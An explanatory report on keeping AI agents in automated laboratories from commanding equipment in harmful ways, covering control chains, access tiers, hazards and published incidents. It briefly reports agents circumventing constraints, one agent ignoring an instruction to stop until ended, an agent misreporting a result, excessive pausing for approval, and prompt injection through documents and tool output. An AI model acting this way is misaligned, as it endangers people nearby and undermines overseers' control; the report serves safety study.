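# Keeping AI Agents in Automated Laboratories Away from Equipment That Can Cause Physical Harm

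## How does an AI agent's decision become a physical movement in a laboratory?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, and uses the results to choose what to do next. In an office, these tools search files, write code or send messages, but in a growing number of automated laboratories they also heat reactors, open gas valves and move robot arms. A wrong choice there can burn somebody or start a fire. Most of the protections a laboratory can use come from engineers in chemical plants and factories, who have spent decades working out who may command a machine, through which computers, and how to stop it after a bad command.

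A language model's output passes through several layers of software and electronics before it can turn on a heater, and most of those layers can be built to refuse a command.

### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, automated equipment performs them, and the results guide the next choice. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two setups that fall short of this. In one, a liquid handler (a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid) runs a script and a person picks the experiments, so the robot does not adapt. In the other, an optimisation program picks the experiments but relies on a person to carry them out. A scientist quoted by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2026) made the same distinction between the automation that robots supply and the "autonomy at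 the level of decision-making" that AI supplies.

Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, described the night shift at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Robots mix powders, bake them in industrial ovens and scan the products with X-rays, while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from home, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. This remote connection is another route to the equipment.

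Such laboratories existed before language-model agents. Xu and colleagues list earlier examples, including Eve, a "robot scientist" that screened compounds for drug leads, and ARES, which grew carbon nanotubes and learned from each run which conditions to try next. In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast their agents, which build their own range of options, with earlier methods that needed a fixed workflow or a predefined range. This difference is important for safety because an optimiser limited to temperatures between 20 and 90 °C cannot select 200 °C, while an agent that writes its own procedure can request any setting the equipment's interface accepts.

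### How far agents reach in 2026

At Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston, GPT-5 designed batches of experiments to make proteins more cheaply, using a mixture of cell components instead of living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, Ginkgo's robotic carts ran each batch and the results went back to the model to design the next, for six rounds. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* put the total at more than 36,000 reactions and the saving at about 40%. In June 2026, Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* reported the founders' plan for laboratories in which human scientists oversee robotic ones.

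Agents do more in AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that its builders described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. One agent plans a procedure, another turns the plan into code for the instruments, and a third schedules and runs the code. In the largest demonstration, AutoDNA wrote digital data into DNA and read it back. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reported for the newspaper China Science Daily that this took 11,382 hardware operations. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished the reagents, and stepped in after a few equipment failures. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that once the operation is set up "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, answered that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and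 biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorisation and the means to monitor and pause an experiment in progress.

An agent can also run on the computer that controls the laboratory apparatus. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did so as a coding agent in the role of experimentalist. Human researchers had assembled the apparatus, described its capabilities to the agents, and configured a separate "safety agent" with preset operating limits, including a maximum voltage and a maximum power.

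### One command, from the agent to the heater

A small self-driving laboratory might have four pieces of equipment. A heated, stirred glass reactor holds a litre of solvent. A supply line feeds it hydrogen, a flammable gas, through an electrically driven valve. A robot arm carries samples from the reactor to a plate reader, which shines light through small wells of liquid and measures how much passes through. An agent is assigned to find the conditions that give the best yield, and it decides to make the next run hotter by heating the reactor to 80 °C.

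The model outputs text, and the program around it recognises part of that text as a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to pass to it, such as "set temperature" and "80". Many laboratories now describe such functions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which an agent finds and calls software tools. When Wu and colleagues withheld the descriptions of AutoDNA's instruments, the programming agent wrote only pseudocode, an outline that no machine could run. With the descriptions, it wrote working commands, such as one that set a thermal cycler (a device that heats and cools samples) to 39 °C.

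The model may decline to make the call, but that isn't a dependable safeguard. Whoever sets up the tools can prevent the call more reliably, because an agent cannot call a tool that the program does not offer. InstrMCP, the software in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), sorts tools into three tiers (safe, unsafe and dangerous), and the chosen tier determines which tools the agent gets. When an agent in the laboratory tries to change an instrument's settings, the experimentalist must first approve the change in a dialog box.

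Scheduling software then decides when the request runs and on which machine. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a deployed version for a chemical analysis instrument. Requests are queued in the order they arrive, programs claim the instrument before using it, and the service keeps a list of approved methods. The researcher can stop the agent, and validation software can reject any action the agent proposes. The design also depends on the agent having no way around the services that authorise it, because a list of approved methods protects very little if the agent can reach the instrument by another path.

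The laboratory may change while a command waits in a queue, so the software in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) rechecks each block of commands at dispatch against a continuously updated software model of the equipment. Schedulers can also change which device a command goes to. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a heater was busy, so AutoDNA's agents rewrote the code to use a free thermal cycler. A limit set for the first device may be wrong for the second.

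**The instrument PC and the driver.** The command next reaches an ordinary desktop computer beside the reactor, which runs the manufacturer's software. A technician at the keyboard can cancel the run, and the software may reject a value outside its permitted range. The driver is software on or near the same computer that translates "set temperature, 80" into the signals this model of reactor accepts. It can reject 300 °C if its programmer set a lower maximum. Without a maximum, it translates that command like any other. In the quantum-spin experiment, the agent was already on the instrument PC, so a scheduler elsewhere in the building could have stopped the agent's commands only if they had to pass through the scheduler.

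A **controller** is the small computer that reads sensors and directly drives actuators, the parts that change the physical world on command. In factories it is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer built for this work; on a laboratory reactor it may be a circuit board in the base. When it receives a target of 80 °C, the controller stores it, then repeatedly reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the target, and raises or lowers the power to the heater. This loop needs no language model and continues if the agent crashes or loses its connection. A controller can reject a target above its configured maximum, but it usually cannot detect whether a chemist or an agent chose the number.

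The heater gets hot whenever current flows through it and has no means of rejecting a command. A separate cut-out with its own temperature sensor can still break the circuit, regardless of the controller's output. The cut-out is part of the safety system, which is separate equipment used only to bring a process to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. Everything else in the chain belongs to the control system, which runs the process in normal operation.

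The reading travels back up the same chain, and the agent uses it to plan its next step. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the condition that was commanded, the condition that actually occurred, and the condition the instruments observed. If the thermometer slips out of the liquid, for example, it measures cool air, so the controller keeps adding power and the solvent passes 80 °C while the agent receives low readings. The reactor overheats even though every check on the commanded temperature worked. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures of this general kind among the persistent problems of biological experiments.

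### The Purdue model

The Purdue model, a standard way for industrial engineers to describe where a computer sits in such a chain, sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University developed it in the early 1990s.

| Level | What belongs there | In the example laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Heater, thermometer, stirrer motor, hydrogen valve, motors of the robot arm |
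| 1 | Controllers | Temperature controller, PLC on the gas supply, control box of the arm |
| 2 | Supervision of one machine or area | Instrument PCs and their drivers, the operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Scheduler, queue, database of experiments |
| 4 | Business network of the site | Office computers, electronic notebooks, chemical ordering |
| 5 | Business network of the whole organisation | Central servers, the connection to the internet |

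Levels 0 to 3 make up operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or change physical equipment. An industrial control system (ICS) is the operational technology that runs a plant or facility. Levels 4 and 5 are office information technology (IT). Laboratories fit these levels only loosely. A plate reader combines Levels 0 and 1 by housing its lamp, motor and controller in one casing, and in a small group one PC may handle Levels 2, 3 and 4. The levels are still useful and are the usual starting point for dividing a network into zones.

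The parts of an AI agent can sit at different levels of the table. The language model normally runs on its vendor's servers, beyond Level 5. The program that turns its output into tool calls can run on a researcher's laptop at Level 4, on a laboratory server at Level 3, or on the instrument PC at Level 2, as in the quantum-spin experiment. In that experiment another agent, the manager, could log in remotely to the experimentalist's computer from a separate one. This kind of arrangement connects the outside world to a machine one level above the controllers. In the Purdue model, instructions are supposed to come down level by level and can be stopped at each boundary, but an agent on the instrument PC skips most of the boundaries.

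### The Model Hardware Standard

Until recently, agents could not operate many laboratory devices because connecting the equipment took too much work. Each instrument usually has its own programming interface, and a specialist had to write the software that connected it to the rest. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for letting agents operate physical devices, which it began developing with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Anthropic says that integration usually takes weeks or months, but takes hours or minutes with MHS. The standard works with models from any company (Fortune, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, 2026) and builds on MCP.

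The core of MHS is a standardised driver that reduces a device to two kinds of command, "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). The driver also lets an agent on the network find the device and learn what it does without a custom translation program. Some facts an agent needs, such as the weight of a robot arm, are not in any code, so users type them into the driver in plain language or give them to an agent that interviews them about their equipment. From these entries the driver produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm as examples of such limits.

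Agents reach the driver through MCP, commands typed at a command line, or code files. Code files suit work that is too fast or too long for a model to reason about at every step. In Anthropic's tests, Claude nudged a laser, watched through a camera where the beam went, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser in a single command. This is efficient, but a person who approves the command approves every movement in the script, and a check that covers only the agent's tool calls is applied once instead of dozens of times. A limit inside the driver still applies to each movement, as long as the script goes through the driver.

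Those limits are only as accurate as the values people enter. If the owner of the example laboratory enters 120 °C as the reactor's maximum and the solvent boils at 78 °C, the driver will still allow temperatures up to 120 °C. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, states that a common driver can give an agent safety information but cannot work out accurate limits, guarantee that the entries are complete, or make a model understand collisions and fluids. It also notes that the reported demonstrations came from Anthropic and participating laboratories, and that no independent programme tests whether devices conform. Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

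MHS does not yet work with equipment that lacks a programming interface, but this limit offers less protection than it seems to, because researchers can work around it. Sisson reports that in the A-Lab's early days, researchers attached a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's announcement still described a research preview that research laboratories and manufacturers could apply to join, and there seem to have been no reports of a wider release since. Anthropic has said it will make the standard open source and publish findings from the preview as part of its guidance on safe deployment.

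## What harm can laboratory equipment do, and what has gone wrong so far?

The harm a bad command can do depends mostly on the device that receives it. In the example laboratory, a wrong setting spoils a measurement on the plate reader but can start a fire in the heated reactor, which has a litre of solvent and a hydrogen line. Most of the mistakes that laboratories have published so far broke equipment or ruined experiments.

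### Kinds of harm

| Harm | Typical equipment | How it injures people |
|---|---|---|
| Crushing, blows and cuts | Robot arms, mobile robots, centrifuges | A moving part strikes or traps somebody, or a tool in the gripper cuts them |
| Burns and fire | Heaters, ovens, hotplates, batteries | Hot surfaces burn skin, or solvent vapour ignites |
| Pressure | Sealed reactors, gas cylinders, pumps | A vessel bursts and throws out fragments |
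| Toxic gas or lack of oxygen | Gas valves, liquid nitrogen supplies, ventilation | Poisonous gas escapes, or nitrogen or argon displaces the oxygen in the room |
| Laser light | Lasers, shutters, motorised mirrors | A direct or reflected beam damages the eye |
| Radiation | X-ray sources, particle accelerators | Radiation damages tissue |
| High voltage | Power supplies, capacitors | Current passes through the body, sometimes from a charge that remains after the power goes off |
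| Loss of room containment | Safety cabinets, fans, airlock doors | Pathogens or toxic dust escape from the room |

The hazards vary by field. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, lists heat, poisoning and dangerous reactions for chemistry. Biology adds the release of organisms, and materials science and physics add extreme conditions and radiation.

People cannot sense several of these hazards. Nitrogen has no smell, nobody feels X-rays, and an infrared laser beam is invisible. In an ordinary laboratory, the person who opened a gas valve usually knows that it is open, but a researcher who walks into an automated laboratory to clear a jam may not know that an agent opened one overnight.

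The quantity of material also matters. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a 2025 review, notes that these laboratories typically handle small amounts of chemicals, which limits the scale of most incidents. Small amounts don't limit the harm from pathogens in the same way, because a few escaped organisms can multiply. They also offer less protection with the example reactor, whose supply line can keep delivering hydrogen after the vessel has leaked.

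Robots bring additional hazards. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists collisions with people, chemical spills, and fires in the lithium batteries of mobile robots. Ordinary fire detectors cannot control these robots, which may keep working through a fire until someone shuts them down by hand.

### Broken doors and colliding arms at the Hein Lab

Some of the best-described equipment accidents come from the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Its researchers write short Python scripts that move a robot arm between a hotplate, a centrifuge, a shaker, a syringe pump and a device that doses powder into vials. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that the dosing device's glass door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. If a programmer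 forgets the command to collect a finished vial, the next vial runs into it.

People, not AI agents, made these mistakes, but the mistakes are still relevant because agents now write the same kind of script for the same kind of equipment.

The laboratory already had some protection. The hotplate had a maximum temperature setting, and some scripts blocked doses of more than 10 mg of powder. But a limit inside one device cannot prevent an accident that involves two devices. For example, a robot arm may reject coordinates that would drive it into the floor but accept coordinates that another arm already occupies.

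RABIT covers some of these combinations. It intercepts each command and compares it with a record of the laboratory's current state, such as which doors are open and whether the gripper holds a vial. Every action has conditions that must be met first. For example, an arm may enter a device only if the door is open. If a condition isn't met, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. After each permitted action, it checks the devices' actual state and stops if this differs from the expected state. Wattoo and colleagues drew up eleven general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab, using existing scripts, the researchers' advice and three months of recorded commands.

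To test RABIT, a collaborator acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to scripts. The scripts ran on a test bench with cheaper robot arms and cardboard or toy versions of the equipment. RABIT detected 8 of the 16 changes. It detected 12 after the team modified it, and adding a simulator that checked the arm's path brought the total to 13, or 81%. It raised no false alarms. Sixteen changes are too few to predict how RABIT would perform in daily use, and Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading the result that way.

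RABIT's misses are more informative than the percentage. Two arms collided because each had its own coordinate system, and converting both to a shared one left an average error of 3 cm. Another experiment continued without its vial because the gripper had no sensor to detect that it was empty. A vial hit the platform because RABIT's checks included the size of the arm but not of the object it was holding. The team later corrected this.

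One arm skipped a command to move to a position it could not reach. A programmer may have added that position to steer the arm around an obstacle. Without it, the arm goes straight from the previous position to the next one and hits the obstacle. An agent that assumes the arm moved as commanded would also be wrong about the arm's position.

To set up these rules, a Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and correcting the entries took about four more. One location had a minus sign instead of a plus.

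### Damage to equipment and injury to people

RABIT's severity scale rises from wasted chemicals to broken glassware, then to damage to walls, platforms and other inexpensive objects, and finally to a robot arm breaking expensive equipment. It has no level for injuries to people. The Hein Lab's researchers had asked for protection against collisions with people as well as equipment, but RABIT does not account for people nearby. It caught all six errors in the top category, which suggests it can protect equipment such as the dosing device but is little evidence that it would protect someone standing beside it.

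Most published safeguards for agents have a similar emphasis. *EAA* (2026), which describes agents that operate instruments for studying materials, presents checks on values such as motor positions as protection against both instrument damage and safety hazards. A limit on motor travel can protect against both if the danger is at a fixed place. It can keep a lens from hitting a sample, for instance, but it cannot protect a person who reaches into the space where the motor is allowed to move.

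In Carnegie Mellon University's trial of MHS, researchers deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. *Model Hardware Standard*, an account of the trials by the technology company noze, reports that the system blocked all six before any device moved. Only the emergency stop directly concerns people's safety, while the other five mainly threaten the equipment and the experiment.

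Protecting the equipment can conflict with protecting people. RABIT stops an experiment when it detects a violation, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues point out that this could leave a robot arm holding a volatile substance where somebody might bump into it. Staff at the Berlinguette Lab, another self-driving laboratory at the same university, told Wattoo and colleagues that the lab had stopped using safety sensors because of the risk of frequent false alarms and malfunctions.

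*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments at the German Aerospace Center with a lightweight KUKA arm sold for work near people. Researchers fitted the arm with sharp tools, such as a screwdriver and a knife, and drove them into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. Even a light laboratory arm could therefore cause serious injury if its gripper holds a needle or a broken vial.

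Chemist Eye is one of the few systems designed around the people in the room. Its cameras look for fires, workers who have collapsed and workers without lab coats, and an AI model that interprets images suggests where to send the robots. Using recordings from a laboratory with three mobile robots at the University of Liverpool, Munguia-Galeano and colleagues found that the system had a success rate of 88% in spotting possible hazards and 95% in choosing a response. They ran the tests in simulation to avoid endangering anyone. An 88% success rate is useful for an additional warning system, but far too low for a system that is people's only protection from the robots.

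### When an agent misunderstands the equipment

An agent can send a harmful command because it misunderstands the situation, reads something misleading, or exceeds a limit to complete its task. Nearly all the evidence from real laboratories concerns misunderstanding.

At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude used MHS to coordinate a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader in a test that measures protein. Its task was to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a protein solution. The protein solution foamed, and the bubbles disrupted the liquid-level sensors and changed how much liquid the pipette drew up. Anthropic says researchers had to guide Claude to see the resulting errors as physical failures and not software bugs. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Claude's first response produced more foam. According to noze, Claude had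 retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid again.

A failed physical action may already have left the sample in a worse state, so retrying it is less sensible than retrying a program that failed because a server was briefly busy. The damage in this case was some foam in a plate, but retrying would be dangerous with a reaction that gives off heat. Once the researchers told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

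Newer models made a comparable mistake on a scanning tunnelling microscope, which studies a surface with an extremely sharp metal tip. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, asked agents to restore damaged tips. In one experiment, the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed, and at first nobody told the agent. The agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue around it, so it ordered longer movements. It later realised that the number of steps it had ordered did not show how far the motor had moved.

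The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage. The agent sent three more commands of 2,000 steps each. Images showed that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nanometres, so the motor was still jammed. The software could also change the drive voltage, but the researchers had withheld that control from the agent for safety. The agent nonetheless finished its task, and a human expert approved the result.

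Nobody was in danger from this microscope. But if a gas valve stuck and an agent responded to the lack of flow by repeatedly telling the valve to open wider, it could release a surge of gas when it came free.

Knowing about the jam from the start helped a capable model. Claude Opus 5 made four short moves of 200 to 500 steps, checked the result after each one, and restored the tip. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model given the same instructions, began with short moves but then repeatedly moved 1,000 to 3,000 steps at a time and failed. Agents also misjudged their own results. In a test with a deliberately bent tip, the agent reported that it could see the crystal's atomic pattern, but the operator rejected the report. The agent never worked out that the tip was bent. A human expert who took over could not get a fully clear image from that tip either.

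An older experiment gives a rough measure of how often such errors occurred. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 tasks on an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine probe. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate, 29%, and most of its errors were in the code it wrote to run the task. The other three models had error rates of 52% to 67%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates should not be applied to current agents. A more durable finding is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well on written questions about materials, did poorly when it had to run the microscope.

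### Knowing a safety rule and seeing the hazard

*LABSHIELD*, a benchmark from March 2026, tests for that same gap in safety knowledge. Sun, Chi and colleagues built 164 tasks around a robot's camera images of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. They tested 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Each model had to answer multiple-choice questions about safety, identify the hazards in a scene in its own words, and write a safe plan, which could mean refusing the task.

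The benchmark's main result is an average drop of 32.0 percentage points from a model's multiple-choice accuracy to its safety score on the open questions. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 76.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 53.7% on the open ones. The drop is not a rate of unsafe actions, and no robot carried out any of the plans.

The two scores are hard to compare because they measure different things. The safety score averages ten measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches the experts' list and how another model, GPT-4o, grades its plan. People with relevant training took the same test and scored 92.0% and 87.3%, so the change of format probably explains only a small part of the models' drop.

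The results on dangerous scenes are more useful for judging physical harm. In tasks where the robot should have stopped and raised an alert, or refused, GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in 32.9% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 22.9%, compared with 5.5% for humans. Sun and colleagues also found that models paid too little attention to transparent glassware. Sharper images helped, and removing the explicit safety rules from the instructions made safety performance substantially worse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

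### Misleading text and overstepped limits

Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as papers, suppliers' data sheets and error messages from instruments. In a prompt injection, somebody places instructions in such text and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, lists web pages, documents and tool output as possible sources, and warns that defences written into the agent's instructions are brittle. The evidence comes from agents in general, not from laboratories. Text can also mislead an agent without hostile intent. For example, an old protocol may give a temperature that is wrong for a new reactor.

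An agent may also understand a limit and go past it to finish its task. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared text-only models with models that could use tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Some agents with tools found ways around their constraints without being prompted to. In 2026, agents also entered outside computer systems during security tests. There is less evidence from laboratories, but Mandal and colleagues observed models departing from their instructions while operating the microscope and considered this a safety concern.

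Laboratory agents can also be too cautious. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, Claude often paused for human approval before steps it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments waited all night. The company preferred this over too little caution.

The cause affects which protection is likely to work. Better sensors and clearer descriptions of the equipment would have helped the agents at Genentech and on the jammed microscope, but would do little against an agent that already understands the limit and looks for another way to reach its goal. A command check outside the agent can help in all of these cases if the agent cannot bypass it.

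### Has an agent's command injured anyone?

The research literature does not appear to contain a documented case of an AI agent's command injuring someone in a laboratory, though a news report or a regulator's file could. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the equipment is safe, because laboratories report accidents poorly.

*A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* (2021) cites a count of over 260 accidents in American chemical laboratories since 2001, most of which injured or killed people. It also cites a 2018 explosion that killed three students at Beijing Jiaotong University. The paper found no authoritative database of laboratory accidents and near misses. In 2014, the US National Research Council recommended an anonymous national reporting system for academic laboratories, and APLU, an association of public universities, reproduces the recommendation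 in its safety guidance.

The lessons of near misses are even easier to lose. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* describes a university laboratory where ungrounded metal equipment gave off sparks several times the day before an explosion. One sign was a cracking sound inside a pressure vessel when somebody pressed the button on its gauge. Nobody investigated the cause, and the university did not pass on what could be learned from the near misses.

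Nobody has published a count of the hours agents have spent controlling dangerous equipment, so the accident rate can't be calculated. Many of the demonstrations used microscopes and liquid handlers, which can do less harm than a furnace or a hydrogen line. Some ran at night with few people nearby, which made an injury less likely but did not make the equipment safer.

Agent-run laboratories could keep better records than ordinary ones. The software that Cheng and colleagues used stores each command with the measurements that followed it, so they could later establish that 6,000 steps had moved the tip only a few nanometres. Other laboratories can learn from such logs only if somebody publishes the failures as well as the successes.

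## Which equipment should an agent be able to command at all?

An agent that has no way to send a command to a hydrogen valve cannot open it, however badly it misunderstands its task. A laboratory therefore has to decide what the agent can reach before it decides how to check the agent's commands. For each device, it can choose from roughly five degrees of access:

| Access | What the agent can do | In the example laboratory | Cost in lost automation |
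|---|---|---|---|
| No interface | Nothing, because a person works the device by hand | A chemist opens the hydrogen supply at the wall | Somebody has to be in the room for each change |
| Read only | See measurements and settings | The agent reads the gas pressure and suggests a new one | Every change waits for a person, who may be asleep |
| Recipe or order | Describe an experiment that other software carries out | The agent orders a two-hour run at 80 °C, and the laboratory's software works the heater and the arm | The agent can run only what the recipe or order format can express |
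| Bounded direct commands | Command a device within fixed limits | The agent sets the heater anywhere from 20 to 90 °C | Settings outside the limits, plus the work of choosing good limits |
| Free commands | Send anything the device accepts | The agent sets any temperature and any valve position | None |

Free commands cost no automation, but they leave all the protection to the controllers and the safety system.

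Security engineers usually start from least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job needs. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that this rule is harder to apply to agents because an agent chooses its own plan, and different plans need different permissions. An agent told to improve the yield in the example laboratory could run the reactor hotter, which requires control of only the heater, or raise the hydrogen pressure, which requires control of the gas valve. Whoever sets the agent's permissions has to decide whether the second plan is acceptable before the agent proposes it.

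### A sputtering system that takes recipes

Sputtering coats a surface with a very thin film. In a vacuum chamber, an electrically charged gas knocks atoms off a block of material, and the atoms settle on a piece of glass. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent make X-ray mirrors this way at Zhejiang University in China. Each mirror was a stack of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick.

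A PLC runs the machine's vacuum and gas equipment, and a Windows workstation controls the power supplies, the moving parts and the measurements. Penkov and colleagues write that the workstation can read the state of the vacuum and gas equipment but cannot command it. However, their diagram shows that both computers can reach the gas equipment, and the agent's recipes set pressures and opened and closed valves. The PLC therefore did not keep all of the gas handling away from the agent. A laboratory with a more dangerous gas would need to check which computers can operate each valve.

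The workstation's control software gives agents access through 17 MCP tools in three tiers. Twelve "Read" tools show the machine's state, logs and rules. Four "Recipe" tools validate, upload, start and abort a recipe, which is a short program listing the steps of a run. One "Manual" tool commands a device directly, as an operator would from a panel. Access to each tier includes the tiers before it. The agent held a key for the Recipe tier, so it could not use the Manual tool.

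Five mechanisms in the control software enforce this:

1. A licence feature determines whether the server for agents starts at all.
2. Each agent connects with a key, and the key carries a tier.
3. Ceilings for the whole installation lower any key that exceeds them. If the site disallows Manual access, a Manual key works only as a Recipe key.
4. The software compares every incoming command with the key's tier, and a command above that tier fails before it reaches the hardware.
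5. Interlocks apply to the agent on the same path as to the operator's panels, so an interlock that stops a person also stops the agent.

Penkov and colleagues describe the result as an agent limited "by construction rather than by instruction". The difference mattered in one episode, when the agent ignored an instruction but could not get past a restriction in the control software. The software was in local mode, in which it accepts no uploads from an agent, so it rejected three of the agent's recipes. The agent's instructions told it to stop in this situation, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed until a supervising AI session ended its run.

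Several of the laboratory's rules are still written instructions that the operator applies, and the software does not enforce them. They include limits on how fast the power may rise and how long a run may last, and a requirement that a person authorise any new pair of materials.

The five mechanisms are a sensible design, but nobody has deliberately tried to break them, so there is little evidence yet about how they hold up under attack. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software, and the paper gives this as a reason for describing the mechanisms without certifying that they work against misuse. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) takes a different approach on a trapped-ion experiment, where a separate layer must authorise each call before it reaches the control server.

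The limits also depend on an accurate description of the machine, because a permission applies to a device's name and protects people only if that name belongs to the right device. While preparing the agent's instructions, Penkov found that the configuration had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. Correct recipes would have opened the wrong valve, and none of the five mechanisms could have detected the error. He corrected the labels before the agent used the real machine. Argon and nitrogen are both inert enough that the swap would probably only have ruined a film, but the same mistake with hydrogen could be dangerous.

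### Laboratories that take orders

GPT-5 had much less freedom at Ginkgo Bioworks than the agent in the sputtering laboratory, which wrote programs for the machine. As Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 submitted a file describing one plastic plate with 384 small wells and the volume of each reagent to put in them. Validation software checked the layout, the controls, the permitted volumes and whether each reagent was in stock. Ginkgo's software then turned the file into instructions for the robots, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written, so GPT-5 never chose how a robot arm moved or how fast a centrifuge spun.

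Some of GPT-5's designs failed validation, so Smith and colleagues had it generate twice as many as they needed. They found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates run over six rounds. In one, GPT-5 had changed a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. The team then added a check for this. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. Each error wasted a plate, but an agent that commanded the pumps directly could have made the same conversion error with a much larger volume.

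The stockroom also limited what GPT-5 could use. GPT-5 suggested many reagents that were not on its list, and people bought the ones they could find and added them for later rounds. This delays the work, but it means the agent can't use a new chemical until a person has supplied it. That is useful protection in a chemistry laboratory, where a robot that handles one solvent safely may not handle another safely.

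At the University of Toronto, the agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* ordered measurements on an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. A researcher approved the measurement method, the volume of each injection, the number of injections and the wells the agent could sample beforehand, and the agent chose what to measure next. It made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Most of these were duplicates or arrived when the instrument was busy, but in one the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission to act.

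About 20 minutes after approving the experiment, the researcher wanted more measurements, but the interface had no way to amend an approved limit. Somebody bypassed the approval step and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 by editing the stored record directly. Extra injections are harmless, but the same kind of edit could raise a temperature limit without a second person seeing it. The laboratory needs an easy way to change limits and record the changes, because people will otherwise make changes without recording them.

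"Recipe or order" covers a wide range of access. The Toronto agent could choose a well, and GPT-5 could choose volumes from a list. The sputtering agent could set electrical currents, gas flows and the position of the sample holder, which is close to commanding those devices directly. The safety of an order-based laboratory depends mostly on what an order can contain. The Toronto checks do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, so a valid order could still specify a dangerous mixture if the laboratory stocks the ingredients.

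### Accelerators and beamlines

Limiting an agent to a fixed set of requests is harder at large research facilities. A particle accelerator has a huge number of settings, and its physicists often need to run experiments that nobody has run before. One bad setting can also interrupt dozens of other experiments.

Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, gives language models the least authority. Its control system manages more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings. In *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues say they want language models to be supportive tools, not autonomous agents. They advise staff to treat everything a model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing. Code that a model writes goes through version control and peer review.

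This caution applies to language models, not to automation in general. The same memo includes plans for machine-learning systems that steer and focus the beam. Most of Fermilab's automation is at or below level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0 a person changes settings by hand, and level 1 includes scripts that hold a setting at its target.

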